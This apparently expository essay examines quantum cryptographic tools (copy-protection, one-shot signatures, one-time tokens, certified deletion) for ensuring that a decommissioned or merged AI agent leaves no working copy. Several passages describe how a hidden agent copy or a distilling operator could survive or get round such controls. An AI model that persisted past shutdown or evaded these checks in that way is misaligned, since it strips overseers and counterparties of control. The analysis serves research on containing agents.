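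Distillation does not produce a full copy. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that the method can preserve selected skills in a smaller system but cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities. Whether this reassures a verifier depends on what the verifier fears, because a student model that has learned only to write software like its teacher might be enough for the party that kept it.

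Companies have tried to prevent distillation by altering their models' answers to make them worse training material. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested such defences and found them generally insufficient, partly because a query meant for distillation looks just like any other. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) show that whether a defence is judged to work depends on what the attacker can do. They describe an attacker by how many queries he can make, what other data he has, and how he interacts with the model.

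In a decommissioning, all three favour the attacker. The party under suspicion is usually the agent's operator, who can query it without limit, see its internal workings if the agent is ordinary data, and draw on years of stored conversations. Anthropic says its newer safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, according to IBTimes UK, but those safeguards work against outsiders. The operator could also have finished training the student long before anybody asked for a shutdown.

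### What the copy-protection theorems say about such a program

An agent may be easy to imitate by distillation but not learnable in the cryptographers' sense, which requires an efficient way to work out its full description. The theorems for unlearnable functions might then apply to the agent, but they would not guarantee much, because somebody could still distil an imitation.

Suppose a pirate receives an agent as a copy-protected program and distils from it a student that answers 80% of ordinary requests acceptably. He sends the program to Bob and the student to Charlie. If the challenges are ordinary requests, both answer acceptably about 80% of the time. If the maker counts this as piracy, no scheme is secure, because the pirate did nothing to the quantum state except run it. If she instead treats 80% as the success rate Charlie can reach by guessing, as the definitions do with ½ for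 one-bit answers, the scheme might be secure, but only because its definition of security permits a fairly good imitation. Stricter challenges, such as reproducing the agent's exact words, would make the agent harder to learn but would no longer measure what the verifier cares about.

Broadbent, Karvonen and Lord (2024) point out in *Uncloneable Quantum Advice* that existing copy-protection covers functions chosen at random from a family and kept secret from the user, such as an encryption function with a random key. This creates a second mismatch, because an agent is one particular program. If the recipient could write an equivalent program from public knowledge, protecting the agent would achieve nothing.

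Broadbent and colleagues give the first constructions that protect a fixed function. One of them hides a string from a fixed sequence of bit strings that are extremely hard to compute. The function takes a string *y* and returns 1 if *y* and the hidden string both have a 1 in an odd number of positions. The user receives the hidden string encoded in BB84 states, which let one person evaluate the function but not two.

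However, the maker must first compute the hidden strings, and the known algorithm takes triple-exponential time. At n = 3, 2^(2^(2^n)) is already 2²⁵⁶. In general, the maker has to be far more powerful than any pirate. A secret that takes that much work to find is safe because nobody can find it independently, whereas an agent's abilities come from training that other companies can repeat, perhaps with some delay.

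### Can an agent be quantum all the way through?

An agent might be harder to imitate if it had no ordinary parts to read. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that no such agent is possible. By "purely quantum" they mean a system that evolves without any measurement or decoherence (the process by which contact with the surroundings makes quantum systems behave classically), in an environment where no basis is special. They require three things of an agent:

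- It builds a model of the world.
- It uses the model to evaluate the likely consequences of different actions.
- It reliably carries out the action with the highest expected utility.

Building a model means copying information from the environment, and the no-cloning theorem forbids this if the environment consists of unknown quantum states. The agent could swap a state into its own memory, but the environment would then no longer contain what the model describes. Evaluating actions requires more copying, because the agent has to try each action on a separate copy of the model. Imperfect copies are possible, but they get worse as the agent makes more of them. The best general method makes two copies with a fidelity (a measure of likeness) of 5/6 or ten with a fidelity of 0.7, and the figure approaches 2/3 as the number grows. A state picked at random has an average fidelity of 1/2.

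Reliable choice fails for a different reason, which applies even if the environment supplies unlimited perfect copies. Suppose an agent wants a qubit to be in state |0⟩ and can either leave it alone or flip it. The agent tests each option on a spare copy and uses the two results to control what happens to a third. If the qubit is |1⟩, the tests give a clear result and the agent flips it. If the state is √(3/4)|0⟩ + √(1/4)|1⟩, leaving it alone would give a fidelity of 0.75 with the target, but the circuit that tests first gives only 0.625. This is because neither test has a clear result, and linearity forces the circuit to carry out a mixture of both options.

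All these problems disappear if the agent knows a basis that contains every relevant state. It can then copy its model freely and choose correctly every time. Adlam and colleagues conclude that agency needs substantial classical resources, above all such a preferred basis.

If an agent can copy information for its own use, anyone who controls its hardware and knows the basis can copy it too. The banknote with its serial number in the computational basis was easy to forge for the same reason. If Adlam and colleagues are right, the information that can be copied includes the agent's observations, memories and model of the world. Encryption could hide this information in storage, but the agent still has to work with it.

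The argument shows that an agent must copy its model of the world, but that model need not include the program that evaluates actions, so it does not follow that every agent can be copied. A copy-protected program survives repeated runs, so it could take an ordinary world-model as input and score one possible action after another. Aaronson (2016), in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, sums up this reusability as "if rockets, then space shuttles". The agent can compare the scores as ordinary numbers without anyone copying the program state.

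Adlam and colleagues consider quantum agents in classical environments but call this category unstable. They argue that an agent that knows the basis doesn't differ meaningfully from a classical agent, and that one that doesn't know it has the same problem as an agent faced with unknown quantum states. A subspace state seems to avoid both problems. Its holder doesn't know a basis in which she could copy it, but the tests supplied with it give answers with certainty. Its quantum nature also matters, because it prevents copying, though it doesn't improve the agent's decisions. This works because whoever prepared the state also supplied the means of using it, so it would not help an agent that had to make sense of unknown quantum states it came across.

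Their definition is also narrow, and the argument does not apply directly to a real quantum computer, which makes measurements all the time. They acknowledge that a system needs no copying if it turns each input into an action in a single calculation. They reply that a table of responses would be impossibly large in a complex environment, and that a neural network in effect copies each value it passes to several units. This is a good reply to anyone who wants an agent without classical parts, but a maker who wants to prevent copying needs only one essential part that nobody can duplicate.

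### Three kinds of copy

Whether somebody has kept a copy of an agent depends on which properties a copy must share with the original. A *state copy* has the same quantum state. A *behavioural copy* gives the same answers, whatever it is made of. A *goal copy* is a different program that pursues the same goals.

The no-cloning theorem is about state copies, which matter most to someone who asks whether the copy would be the same individual. In his talk, Aaronson lists puzzles that arise if people are ordinary data. If a computer runs three copies of you and takes a majority vote to correct errors, are there three of you or one? If you email yourself to Mars, do you have to delete the version on Earth to be sure of waking up on Mars? He suggests that these puzzles would mostly go away if identity depended on molecular-level details, because the no-cloning theorem would then make each person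 "quantumly copy-protected software". You could still travel to Mars by quantum teleportation, but this necessarily destroys the original.

Aaronson presents this as speculation, and he accepts that future technology could in principle make extremely realistic copies of people that lack only some core of unpredictability. Gidney's argument challenges this idea, since an isolated core with a limited number of qubits would gradually reveal itself as it affected behaviour. But even if Aaronson is right, that doesn't help the other party in Dai's merger. She would still have to worry about a copy that lacked the agent's true identity but negotiated, planned and wrote code just as well. State copies matter more to the agent itself, if it cares whether it survives.

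Copy-protection and secure leasing deal with behavioural copies. A distilled student is a partial one.

No definition in unclonable cryptography covers goal copies. Adlam and colleagues give an example that shows why. Somebody is deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. She values getting wet at −10 and exercise at +5, so a walk is worth −5 in the rain and +5 otherwise. With an 80% chance of rain, the expected value of walking is

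0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3.

If the bus is worth 0, she takes the bus.

Suppose an agent making this decision is a copy-protected program with an excellent weather model. Its operator returns the program state and passes every check, but he keeps a piece of paper with "−10, +5" on it. He gives the two numbers to a new program, which has its own code and a worse weather model. On the same morning, this program estimates a 30% chance of rain, calculates a value of 0.3 × (−5) + 0.7 × 5 = +2, and walks. In the piracy game, this is a wrong answer, and a program that often disagrees with the original does not count as a copy. But the new program pursues exactly the same goals as the agent that shut down.

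The operator could have learned the agent's goals without the piece of paper. The original agent walks whenever the chance of rain is below 50%, and this threshold is the only part of its goals that affects its choices. Somebody who can show it any forecast can find the threshold by binary search. Each decision halves the range of possible values, so seven decisions narrow it from 100 percentage points to less than one. No scheme can protect a function that can be learned from its behaviour, so none can protect these goals, even if the weather model is unlearnable.

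Real goals may be much harder to write down. An agent based on machine learning may have no list of values, only tendencies spread across billions of numbers, and a short summary might miss what matters. A goal copy would then need to be something closer to a behavioural copy. But an agent that understood its own goals could explain them to a successor in ordinary language, and some organisations publish the principles they want their agents to follow.

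Dai's merger makes goals especially hard to contain. The new AI has to combine the two original utility functions, so both sides need those functions in a form they can write into it. A's goals would therefore remain as ordinary data even if every copy of A were gone, and anybody who had them could try to build another agent to pursue them. That agent would have to start without the resources A handed over, which is the protection for B that Dai's proposal already relied on.

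## Unclonable keys for an agent stored as ordinary data

A hidden copy that starts without the original's resources is far less dangerous than one that still controls them. The parties to a merger could therefore leave the agent as ordinary data on an ordinary computer and use an unclonable version of only something it needs, such as a key that controls its money or a token that lets its program run. This would not rule out hidden copies, but at most one copy of the agent would have the key.

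An unclonable key works only if the agent cannot make the same key twice, because the agent may have made the key itself. Most unclonable states don't meet this condition, because whoever makes one knows how to make it again.

### Quantum lightning

*Quantum lightning* is designed to pass it. Anyone can produce a quantum state, called a bolt, with a serial number, and anyone can check that the two match. But nobody can produce two bolts with the same serial number, not even the maker of the first. Publicly checkable quantum money gives a weaker guarantee, because it only has to stop forgers from copying notes that an honest bank made.

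The maker of a bolt prepares a large superposition and measures part of it. The result is the bolt's serial number, which she does not choose, and the unmeasured part is the bolt. Her procedure is public and she can run it as often as she likes, but each run gives a different number.

Researchers proposed quantum lightning in 2009, and Zhandry later defined it formally. Until 2025, every construction relied on a new assumption that few cryptographers had studied. Quantum money needs only indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) and one-way functions. However, Çakan, Khurana and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Cryptographic Futility of Non-Collapsing Measurements* that no black-box construction from those two tools can produce quantum lightning. Quantum lightning therefore probably needs a further assumption, unless someone finds a very different kind of construction.

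### A hash function that can hold many inputs at once

A hash function turns a long string into a shorter one, so many inputs share each output. It is *collision-resistant* if nobody can efficiently find two inputs with the same output.

Suppose someone prepares a superposition of all possible inputs, computes the hash of each and measures only the output. She gets a random output *y*, and her remaining qubits are in a superposition of all the inputs that hash to *y*. In a sense she holds a huge number of colliding inputs, but she can read only one, because reading it destroys the rest.

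The output *y* could serve as a serial number if there were a way to check the superposition. For most hash functions, no efficient test seems able to tell the superposition from a single input, which anybody could copy. One way to get quantum lightning is to find a collision-resistant hash function that has such a test, which makes it *non-collapsing*. Ryan Amos, Marios Georgiou, Aggelos Kiayias and Zhandry proposed one in 2020, but another researcher found a fatal flaw in their security proof.

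Shmueli and Zhandry (2025), in *On One-Shot Signatures, Quantum vs Classical Binding, and Obfuscating Permutations*, gave the first construction with a valid proof. It scrambles an n-bit input *x* with a secret permutation, a rule that rearranges all the n-bit strings. The first *r* bits of the result are the hash *y*. The remaining bits select a string *u* from a secret coset that depends on *y*. Everyone receives three programs:

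- The *forward program* takes *x* and returns *y* and *u*.
- The *inverse program* takes *y* and *u* and returns *x*, or an error if *u* is not in the coset for *y*.
- The *dual test* takes *y* and a string *v*. It reports whether *v* is in the orthogonal complement of the subspace from which the coset was shifted.

To make a bolt, the user runs the forward program on a superposition of all inputs, uses the inverse program to erase *x*, and measures *y*. This leaves her with a coset state, the same kind of state that protects leased programs and decryption keys. In those schemes the maker picks the coset and knows its description, whereas here the measurement of *y* determines the coset and the three programs hide its description from the user.

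If the programs are oracles, the security proof needs no computational assumption. Shmueli and Zhandry remove the extra structure from the oracles step by step until the attacker has to find a collision in a random two-to-one function, which earlier work had shown to be hard.

Replacing the oracles with obfuscated code was harder because of the secret permutation. Puncturing, the usual technique, hides a function's value at one input. But a permutation uses every output exactly once, so anyone who knows all the other values can work out the missing one. Shmueli and Zhandry instead alter the code so that it swaps the hidden output with another, without revealing the swap. Their plain-model proof assumes a strong form of iO, strong one-way functions and the hardness of learning with errors.

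### How a key signs one message

A digital signature proves that the owner of a secret signing key approved a message, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Amos and co-authors also introduced one-shot signatures, which use quantum signing keys that work only once. These keys serve as the flames in quantum fire. Shmueli and Zhandry's hash function provides such keys, with *y* as the public key and the coset state as the signing key.

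Huang and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *A Simple and Efficient One-Shot Signature Scheme*, found a simple way to sign. A signature on a bit is any string in the coset that starts with that bit. In a toy version with three qubits, suppose that the coset for some *y* is {001, 010, 100, 111}. The signing key is

½(|001⟩ + |010⟩ + |100⟩ + |111⟩).

Suppose the owner wants to sign the bit 0. She measures only the first qubit.

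1. If she gets 0, her state is (|001⟩ + |010⟩)/√2. She measures the other two qubits and gets a signature, say 010.
2. If she gets 1, her state is (|100⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and both strings start with the wrong bit. She applies a Hadamard operation to each qubit, flips the sign of every string that the dual test rejects, and applies the Hadamard operations again. The test accepts only 000 and 111, so the state changes as follows:

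(|100⟩ + |111⟩)/√2
→ ½(|000⟩ + |011⟩ − |100⟩ − |111⟩)
→ ½(|000⟩ − |011⟩ + |100⟩ − |111⟩)
→ (|001⟩ + |010⟩)/√2.

She can now finish as in the first case. Anyone can check the signature by giving *y* and 010 to the inverse program and confirming that it returns no error and that the string starts with 0.

Signing uses up the key because it leaves only a single string. The owner can apply the correction again to try to get a string that starts with 1, but in a coset of N strings, the chance of getting a different string is only about 4/N. The toy coset is too small to protect anyone, since the correction would turn 010 into another valid string three times out of four. In *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues (2026) suggest sizes that give 2³⁸⁴ strings at a security level of λ = 128.

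She could also try to make the same key again, but the public key at those sizes has 32,512 bits, and she can't control which one she gets.

The general proof covers every other strategy. Two signatures under one public key are two strings from the same coset. The inverse program turns them into two different inputs with the same hash, which is a collision. So anyone who could sign twice could find collisions, however they obtained the key.

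The strings 001 and 010 are both signatures on the bit 0, and finding both would also give a collision. *Quantum Key Exchange from Public Quantum Money* (2026) notes that the known constructions rule out two signatures on the same message as well as two signatures on different messages. This stronger property matters for one-time programs.

### A dishonest maker and an honest setup

In the security game for one-shot signatures, the attacker may prepare the key however he likes, because there is no honest maker as there is in the games for certified deletion, copy-protection and leasing. He receives the public programs and produces a public key, two messages and two signatures. He wins if both signatures are valid.

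But somebody has to generate the three programs honestly. Anyone who kept the secrets inside them would know every coset and could sign any number of messages under any key. The setup still requires much less trust than a notary for agents would, because it happens once for all users and the people who run it never see an agent's code. It is also an ordinary computation, so in principle several parties who distrust one another could run it jointly without any of them learning the secrets.

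Muraleedharan and colleagues wrote out the quantum circuits for a one-shot scheme, without the obfuscation, and saved qubits by leaving out the secret permutation. Honest users still get the same keys, but the shortcut removes the protection against dishonest makers. A dishonest user can start two runs from entangled qubits, and both runs then produce a signing key for the same public key. Obfuscating the circuits does not stop this attack. The paper suggests changing how key generation treats unusual starting states, a protection the shortcut still needs to be secure.

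### Shorter keys

Shmueli and Zhandry's first scheme signs a message one bit at a time, using a separate set of qubits for each. It also reads the message bit from the hash function's input rather than from the coset string, which makes signing more complicated and leaves a tiny chance of failure. Huang and Vaikuntanathan's scheme, first released in October 2025, signs a whole message with one state and never fails.

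In November 2025, Shmueli and Zhandry's *Unclonable Cryptography in Linear Quantum Memory* made the keys smaller still. Long messages had been a problem because an owner who measures 128 qubits at once will almost never get the 128 bits she wants, and the dual test cannot correct the wrong bits while keeping the right ones. The paper adds further tests that let her keep the right bits and correct all the others in parallel. It also gives a security proof that allows smaller cosets.

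The table uses Huang and Vaikuntanathan's figures for the first scheme and leaves out constant factors, so the last column shows only the rough scale.

| Scheme | Qubits in the signing key, oracle model | Qubits in the signing key, plain model | Oracle-model figure at λ = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmueli and Zhandry, first scheme | λ⁴ | λ⁴ | 268 million |
| Huang and Vaikuntanathan | λ² | λ² | 16,384 |
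| Shmueli and Zhandry, November 2025 | λ | λ or λ², depending on the assumptions | 128 |

An owner may have to store her key for months before signing anything, so the number of qubits in the key matters more than the number she needs briefly while making it.

### Transferring an agent's money to its successor

Suppose agent A has accounts at ten banks that do not share records. A has generated a one-shot key, and each bank has agreed to obey only instructions signed under A's public key. A and another agent, B, have designed a successor, C.

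1. C generates its own one-shot key and publishes the public half.
2. A signs the message "C's public key now controls all my accounts". This uses up A's signing key.
3. B checks the signature on an ordinary computer. She then signs a similar message for her own accounts, and both agents shut down.
4. A year later, a hidden copy of A starts. It has A's code, A's memories and the old signature, and it tells one of the banks to send it the money. The bank asks for a signature, which the copy cannot produce.

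The copy cannot have A's signing key. An ordinary backup doesn't contain the key, because nobody can write it down as ordinary data. If someone had moved the key's quantum state to the copy's computer before the merger, A could not have signed in step 2, and B would have kept her money. The copy can generate a new key, but no bank will recognise its public key.

With a one-shot key, the signature B receives is evidence that no conflicting signature exists or ever will exist, so she doesn't need to know whether there is a copy. If the signature were an ordinary one, she would have to worry that a copy had already sent a conflicting instruction to a bank that had not yet heard of the merger.

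If all the banks shared one trusted record of transfers, ordinary signatures would be enough. The record would show that the first instruction had emptied the accounts, and the banks would ignore later instructions. Blockchains provide such a record for parties who don't trust one another. One-shot signatures are therefore most useful to agents who have no shared record, or who don't want their agreement to depend on one.

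A one-shot key makes everyday business more awkward. To pay a supplier $10,000 before the merger, A must generate a second key and sign a message such as "Pay this supplier $10,000. My second public key controls the rest." Each payment adds a signature to a chain, and C must show the banks the whole chain. Shmueli and Zhandry describe the same kind of chain for quantum money, which lets people pay each other over ordinary communication lines.

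Signing is also irreversible, so if A signs first and B then refuses, A has lost its money to C. Dai's fallback rule helps because C would then act exactly as A would have.

In the definition that Casper and colleagues use, a separate procedure checks that a signing key works and returns it intact. But the test needs the quantum state itself, so to convince B, A would have to give her the key and trust her not to sign with it. It is simpler for B to wait for the signature.

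### What a surviving copy can still do

The copy loses only A's authority over the accounts. It can run on any computer it can access, and it remembers everything A knew at the time of the backup. It can work for pay, write software, break into other systems, reveal A's secrets or persuade people to help it. It can also pretend to be A to anyone who doesn't ask for a signature.

A copy of A can also use any other powers A had that depend on ordinary data, such as passwords, cloud accounts and access codes for machinery. To prevent this, each of these would have to be tied to the one-shot key before the merger, and whoever controls the asset would have to require a signature every time. A bank that lets customers regain access by answering security questions would probably give the copy access. But without some method of recovery, a fault in A's quantum memory would make the money permanently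 inaccessible.

With one-shot signatures, an agent can therefore exist without having authority. This suits Dai's merger well if B mainly fears losing the resources that A promised, but it helps much less if A is dangerous because of what it can do with a rented computer.

### Tokens that let a program run once

A maker could also try to restrict how the agent itself is run. A user can run a *one-time program* on only one input of their choice. Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced the idea in 2008, using special hardware that destroys itself after use. Quantum versions replace the hardware with a *one-time token*, a quantum state that the user must use up each time they run the program.

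*Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2025) gives a construction for one-time protection of programs that make random choices, including generative AI models. Gunn and Movassagh have in mind a company that charges per query but wants customers to run the model on their own computers.

1. The company picks a secret subspace for each bit of the input. The token consists of the matching subspace states.
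2. To run the program on an input, the customer measures one state for each bit, in the computational basis if the bit is 0 and in the Hadamard basis if it is 1. The results form a *tag* for that input.
3. He gives the input and the tag to an obfuscated program that the company has published. The program checks that each result is a non-zero string from the right subspace, or from its orthogonal complement if the bit is 1.
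4. If the tag is valid, the program hashes the input and the tag together, uses the hash as its source of randomness, and returns the answer.

A customer who has measured a state for an input bit of 0 cannot change the bit to 1. Like the pirate in the two-oracle copy-protection scheme, he has almost no chance of also getting a non-zero string from the complement.

It must also be practically impossible for him to find a second valid tag for the same input. The program would accept that tag and use it to produce new randomness, and therefore a new answer. Gunn and Movassagh corrected an early version of their paper that had overlooked this.

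The token does not depend on the program, so a token for a large language model is no bigger than one for a dice-rolling program. The customer only has to store some qubits and measure them in two bases, and an ordinary computer does the rest. If the customer makes a tag for a fixed-length hash of the input, the token needs roughly λ² qubits, or about 16,000 at λ = 128.

### Why the answers must be unpredictable

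Anne Broadbent, Gus Gutoski and Douglas Stebila proved in 2013 that no quantum token can limit a customer to a single run of a program that always gives the same answer to the same input. The customer can measure only the answer, which the input already determines, then reverse the computation to get the token back and use it on another input. The same method lets people run a copy-protected program repeatedly.

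Random answers prevent this. Different tags lead to different random choices, which almost always give different answers. Reading the answer therefore uses up the token, just as reading the tag would.

Gunn and Movassagh's theorem requires that no input have a likely answer. If the most likely answer has probability at most 2^(−τ) and the customer makes *q* queries, the effects of measuring the answer and measuring the tag differ by at most about *q*³ × 2^(−τ). With τ = 128 and a million queries, this bound is about 2⁻⁶⁸. A language model that writes a long story could meet the requirement. But if a customer asks it for the capital of France, the answer is almost certainly "Paris", so the customer can recover the token and ask again.

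Padding the answer with random letters would not help, because the customer could read "Paris" and leave the padding unmeasured. Many of an agent's most important outputs, such as a decision to buy or sell, are also short, so one-time tokens do little to limit an agent whose user wants only its decisions.

The theorem treats the obfuscated program as a black box. It also covers only a cheat who submits one query, has the full answer measured, and then tries to get a different answer. Gunn and Movassagh say they do not regard this as the final definition of security.

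Gupte, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited*, independently found almost the same construction and proved more about it. They compare the token with an imaginary oracle that keeps a record of what its user has learned. The user can make and reverse queries any number of times, but while the record contains one input, the oracle will not answer queries about any other. They prove that, in the oracle model, a token gives its holder no more than access to this oracle would. The strength of this guarantee depends on the program, because the record is easy to erase for predictable programs.

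They also proved that in the plain model, under standard assumptions, some programs with highly unpredictable answers have no secure one-time version. Even in the oracle model, one program looks very random to somebody who sees one answer, but its one-time version reveals the entire program. Unpredictable answers are therefore necessary for protection but don't guarantee it. For real code, they proved security only for certain cryptographic functions, such as a type of pseudorandom function.

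### Programs that remember

Agents also have memories, which separate tokens do not protect. A user with several tokens could save an agent's memory, ask the agent a question, then restore the memory and ask a different question. This would give the user two versions of the agent with different histories.

Liu, Raizes and colleagues prevent this in *Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (2026) by combining one-time programs with one-shot signatures. In their basic tool, users can generate as many tokens as they like, but each token has a serial number that forms part of the program's input, and a user can run the program on only one input for each serial number. They link these tokens so that each step uses up one token and passes the program's hidden memory on to the next. The user chooses what to ask but cannot go back to an earlier memory state or continue from the same one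 twice.

The maker can build a limit into the program, for example by having it count its steps and stop after a million. The quantum state hardly grows as the limit rises. In another version, the user can prove to a verifier how much he has run the program in total.

An agent in this form could move to another computer over an ordinary connection. The receiving computer generates a new token and sends the token's serial number to the sender. The sender then uses up its own token to approve that number, after which only the receiver can continue from where the agent left off. A protected agent would thus have one current state at a time, even though anyone can copy its code.

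So far the proof holds only in the oracle model. Predictable answers are still a problem, because a user may be able to reverse a step whose result was certain. Gupte and colleagues' negative results for real code also apply, since a one-time program is a special case.

### Whoever has the unlocked program needs no token

In Gunn and Movassagh's construction, the company starts with the ordinary program, obfuscates it, publishes the result and keeps the secret it uses to make tokens. It can issue more tokens whenever it wants, but it doesn't need any, because it can run the original program.

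This arrangement is good enough for a company that wants to withdraw an agent from its customers. The company stops issuing tokens, and once customers run out of them, they can no longer use their copies of the obfuscated program, provided the agent's answers are unpredictable enough. Customers may still have trained an imitation of the agent on the answers they collected.

Tokens provide much less assurance to someone who distrusts the company itself, or to B in Dai's merger. A ran as an ordinary program before the two agents met, so A or its operator could have kept the unlocked version, and B couldn't rule this out however many tokens were used. Liu and colleagues' programs have the same weakness, because their maker also starts with the ordinary code.

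A one-shot signing key comes from a quantum measurement and never exists as ordinary data, so there is no unrestricted version to keep. It can therefore restrict even the agent that made it, whereas a token restricts only people who never had the original program.

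## How far hardware and constructions are from protecting an agent

The one-shot signing key is the most useful tool for agents that distrust each other, because it binds even the agent that made it, but it is one of the hardest to build. The easiest tools need only equipment that prepares and measures one photon at a time. Others also need a memory that keeps a quantum state intact for months, an error-correcting quantum computer, or obfuscated programs, which are extremely slow.

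### What each tool needs

The table runs roughly from the easiest tool to the hardest.

| Tool | Quantum operations | What the holder must store | Obfuscated program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified deletion, checked by the maker | Preparing and measuring single qubits | The ciphertext, until he reads or deletes it | None |
| Wiesner's quantum money | Preparing and measuring single qubits | The note, until he spends it | None |
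| Unclonable encryption of one bit | Preparing and measuring single qubits, with few losses | The ciphertext, until he reads it | None |
| One-time token | Preparing entangled states, measuring single qubits | The token, until he runs the program | Runs on an ordinary computer |
| Leased decryption key | Decrypting in superposition | The key, for the whole lease | None |
| One-shot signing key | Running public programs in superposition | The key, until he signs | Runs in superposition |
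| Copy-protected program | Running the whole program in superposition | The program state, for as long as he uses it | Runs in superposition |

Broadbent and Islam designed certified deletion to tolerate noise and to require only single-qubit devices of honest users. Unclonable encryption now has equally modest requirements. *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) shows that the work of encrypting and decrypting one bit grows in proportion to the number of qubits. A 254-qubit ciphertext, which limits the cheaters' advantage to 2⁻¹²⁸, therefore takes a few hundred single-qubit operations.

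Two additions to certified deletion would be useful to agents that distrust each other, but neither is possible with single-photon equipment. The first lets anyone check a deletion certificate. In the construction by Chung and colleagues, whoever makes the ciphertext must compute a digital signature in superposition and attach it, which takes a quantum computer. The second, from *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, lets the client work without any quantum equipment, but the server then has to evaluate cryptographic functions in superposition.

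One-time tokens are easier for the user, who measures the token and then runs the program on an ordinary computer. Gunn and Movassagh therefore suggest that even a small, noisy quantum device could protect a very large program. The obfuscator would still have to process the whole program.

### Certified deletion with twisted light

*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023) reports the first laboratory demonstration of certified deletion. The experiment used the *orbital angular momentum* of photons. The phase of the light in such a beam winds around the beam's axis like a spiral staircase, and the number and direction of the turns can carry information. One turn to the left or right gives a qubit. Allowing more turns gives a system with four or eight levels, which can carry two or three bits per photon.

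A laser shone into a crystal that occasionally converts one photon into a pair. One photon of each pair went to a detector, which signalled that the other was on its way. The other passed through Alice's light modulator, a programmable screen that gave it the chosen twist, and then through Bob's, which he used to test it for one particular state. Alice used states with a definite number of turns for the message. For the deletion traps, she used equal superpositions of all those states, which correspond to the Hadamard basis.

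| Levels per photon | Highest error rate the scheme can tolerate | Measured error rate | Message bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.0% | 0.96% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 18.9% | 2.4% | 1.60 |
| 8 | 24.7% | 7.2% | 1.85 |

The last column is calculated. A two-level photon could carry one bit, but correcting errors uses about 0.08 bits and removing what a cheat might have learned uses another 0.08, leaving 0.84. Going from four levels to eight adds little because the error rate triples.

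The most important limitation is that Bob had no quantum memory, so he had to choose whether to read or delete each photon as soon as it arrived. He could also test for only one state at a time, and the equipment was slow, since only about 1,000 of the 22,000 photons that entered it each second came out. Preparing and measuring the states is less of a problem, because the error rates are comfortably low.

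Hufnagel and colleagues suggest a use that avoids storage. Alice repeatedly sends Bob a software licence, and Bob deletes each transmission and proves the deletion until he wants to use the licence. This would not help retire an agent, because Alice must keep the original to keep sending it.

### Why unclonable encryption needs better equipment

In quantum key distribution, the two sides can agree afterwards which photons arrived and ignore the rest. Gottesman pointed out in *Uncloneable Encryption* that this is impossible in his scheme, because the photons already carry the message. Every lost photon damages the error-correcting code that protects the message, and no code can repair the loss of more than half the photons. If one could, someone who collected the lost photons could read the message too. At a typical loss of 0.2 decibels per kilometre, an optical fibre absorbs half the photons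 in about 15 kilometres, even with perfect sources and detectors.

Ray and Škorić (2025), in *Unclonable Encryption with Continuous Variables*, propose using laser pulses and ordinary telecommunications detectors instead of single photons. A light wave has two properties, called quadratures, that cannot both be precise. *Squeezing* the light makes one quadrature less noisy and the other noisier. The sender writes each bit as a small shift in the less noisy quadrature, and the key reveals which one that is. A pirate who measures the noisier quadrature learns almost nothing about the bit.

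The proposal gives a design and a security proof but no experiment. In its worked example, a ciphertext has 1,000 pulses and the reader misreads about 0.3% of them. An error-correcting code repairs up to 16 mistakes, so decryption fails less than once in a million attempts. But the example assumes squeezing that reduces the noise by a factor of about 1,500. In 2016, Henning Vahlbruch and colleagues set a record with a factor of about 32. The sender could use less squeezing if the shifts were larger, but a pirate could also read larger shifts more easily.

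### A banknote held in a cloud of atoms

In *Quantum cryptography integrating an optical quantum memory* (2025), Mamann, Nieddu and colleagues implemented a version of Wiesner's money, the first cryptographic experiment to include a quantum memory. The bank wrote each secret state into the polarisation of a very weak laser pulse. A control laser then transferred the pulse into a cloud of cold caesium atoms, which served as the client's wallet. When the client spent the money, the control laser turned the stored excitation back into light, and a vendor measured it in one of two bases.

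The memory returned 77% of the light. A memory that returns less than half would be insecure, because a forger could give half the photons to each of two vendors and blame the memory for the losses. With an average of one photon per pulse, 0.78% of the results were wrong, compared with 0.36% without storage.

With perfect equipment, that error rate would be far too low to suggest forgery, since *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024) gives 25% as the error rate that forging two notes introduces. Real equipment makes forgery easier, because a forger can use the losses to conceal it and can exploit pulses that contain two photons. Mamann and colleagues calculated a stricter threshold that allows for both problems, and their result was still about 20 standard deviations below it.

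However, they stored each state for only one microsecond. They calculate that the scheme would stop being secure after about six microseconds, long enough for light to travel 1.2 kilometres through a fibre. The 28 states also went in and out of the memory one at a time, so it never held the whole note. To collect enough data, they repeated the same 28 states 4,000 times. A real bank could not do this, because a forger could learn the states from the repetitions.

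*Toward multi-purpose quantum communication networks* (2026) describes reliable long-term quantum memory as "way out of reach, even today" and implements a token scheme by Adrian Kent and colleagues that does not need it. The holder stores only ordinary data and can redeem the token at one of several agreed places. Because no message can travel between those places faster than light, the holder cannot coordinate a second redemption. The scheme needs trusted representatives at the agreed places, so it cannot replace a signing key that an agent can keep for months and use anywhere.

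### How long a quantum state can survive

*Long-lived quantum memories with rare-earth ions doped in crystals* (Sa, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three lifetimes for a quantum memory, and the shortest is the one that matters for cryptography. Reports of memories that last for hours can therefore be misleading.

| What survives | Best result that Sa and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| The timing of atomic nuclei, on which a memory could rely | About 6 hours |
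| An ordinary laser pulse, stored and retrieved | 53 minutes |
| A pulse of about one photon, stored and retrieved | On the order of a minute |

The nuclei behave like tiny magnets that rotate in step, and a memory stores information in how their rotations relate. *Practical quantum tokens* (Kukharchyk, Boche and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent record of up to 18 hours for the nuclei alone, but still calls the memory the "key and unsolved challenge" for quantum tokens.

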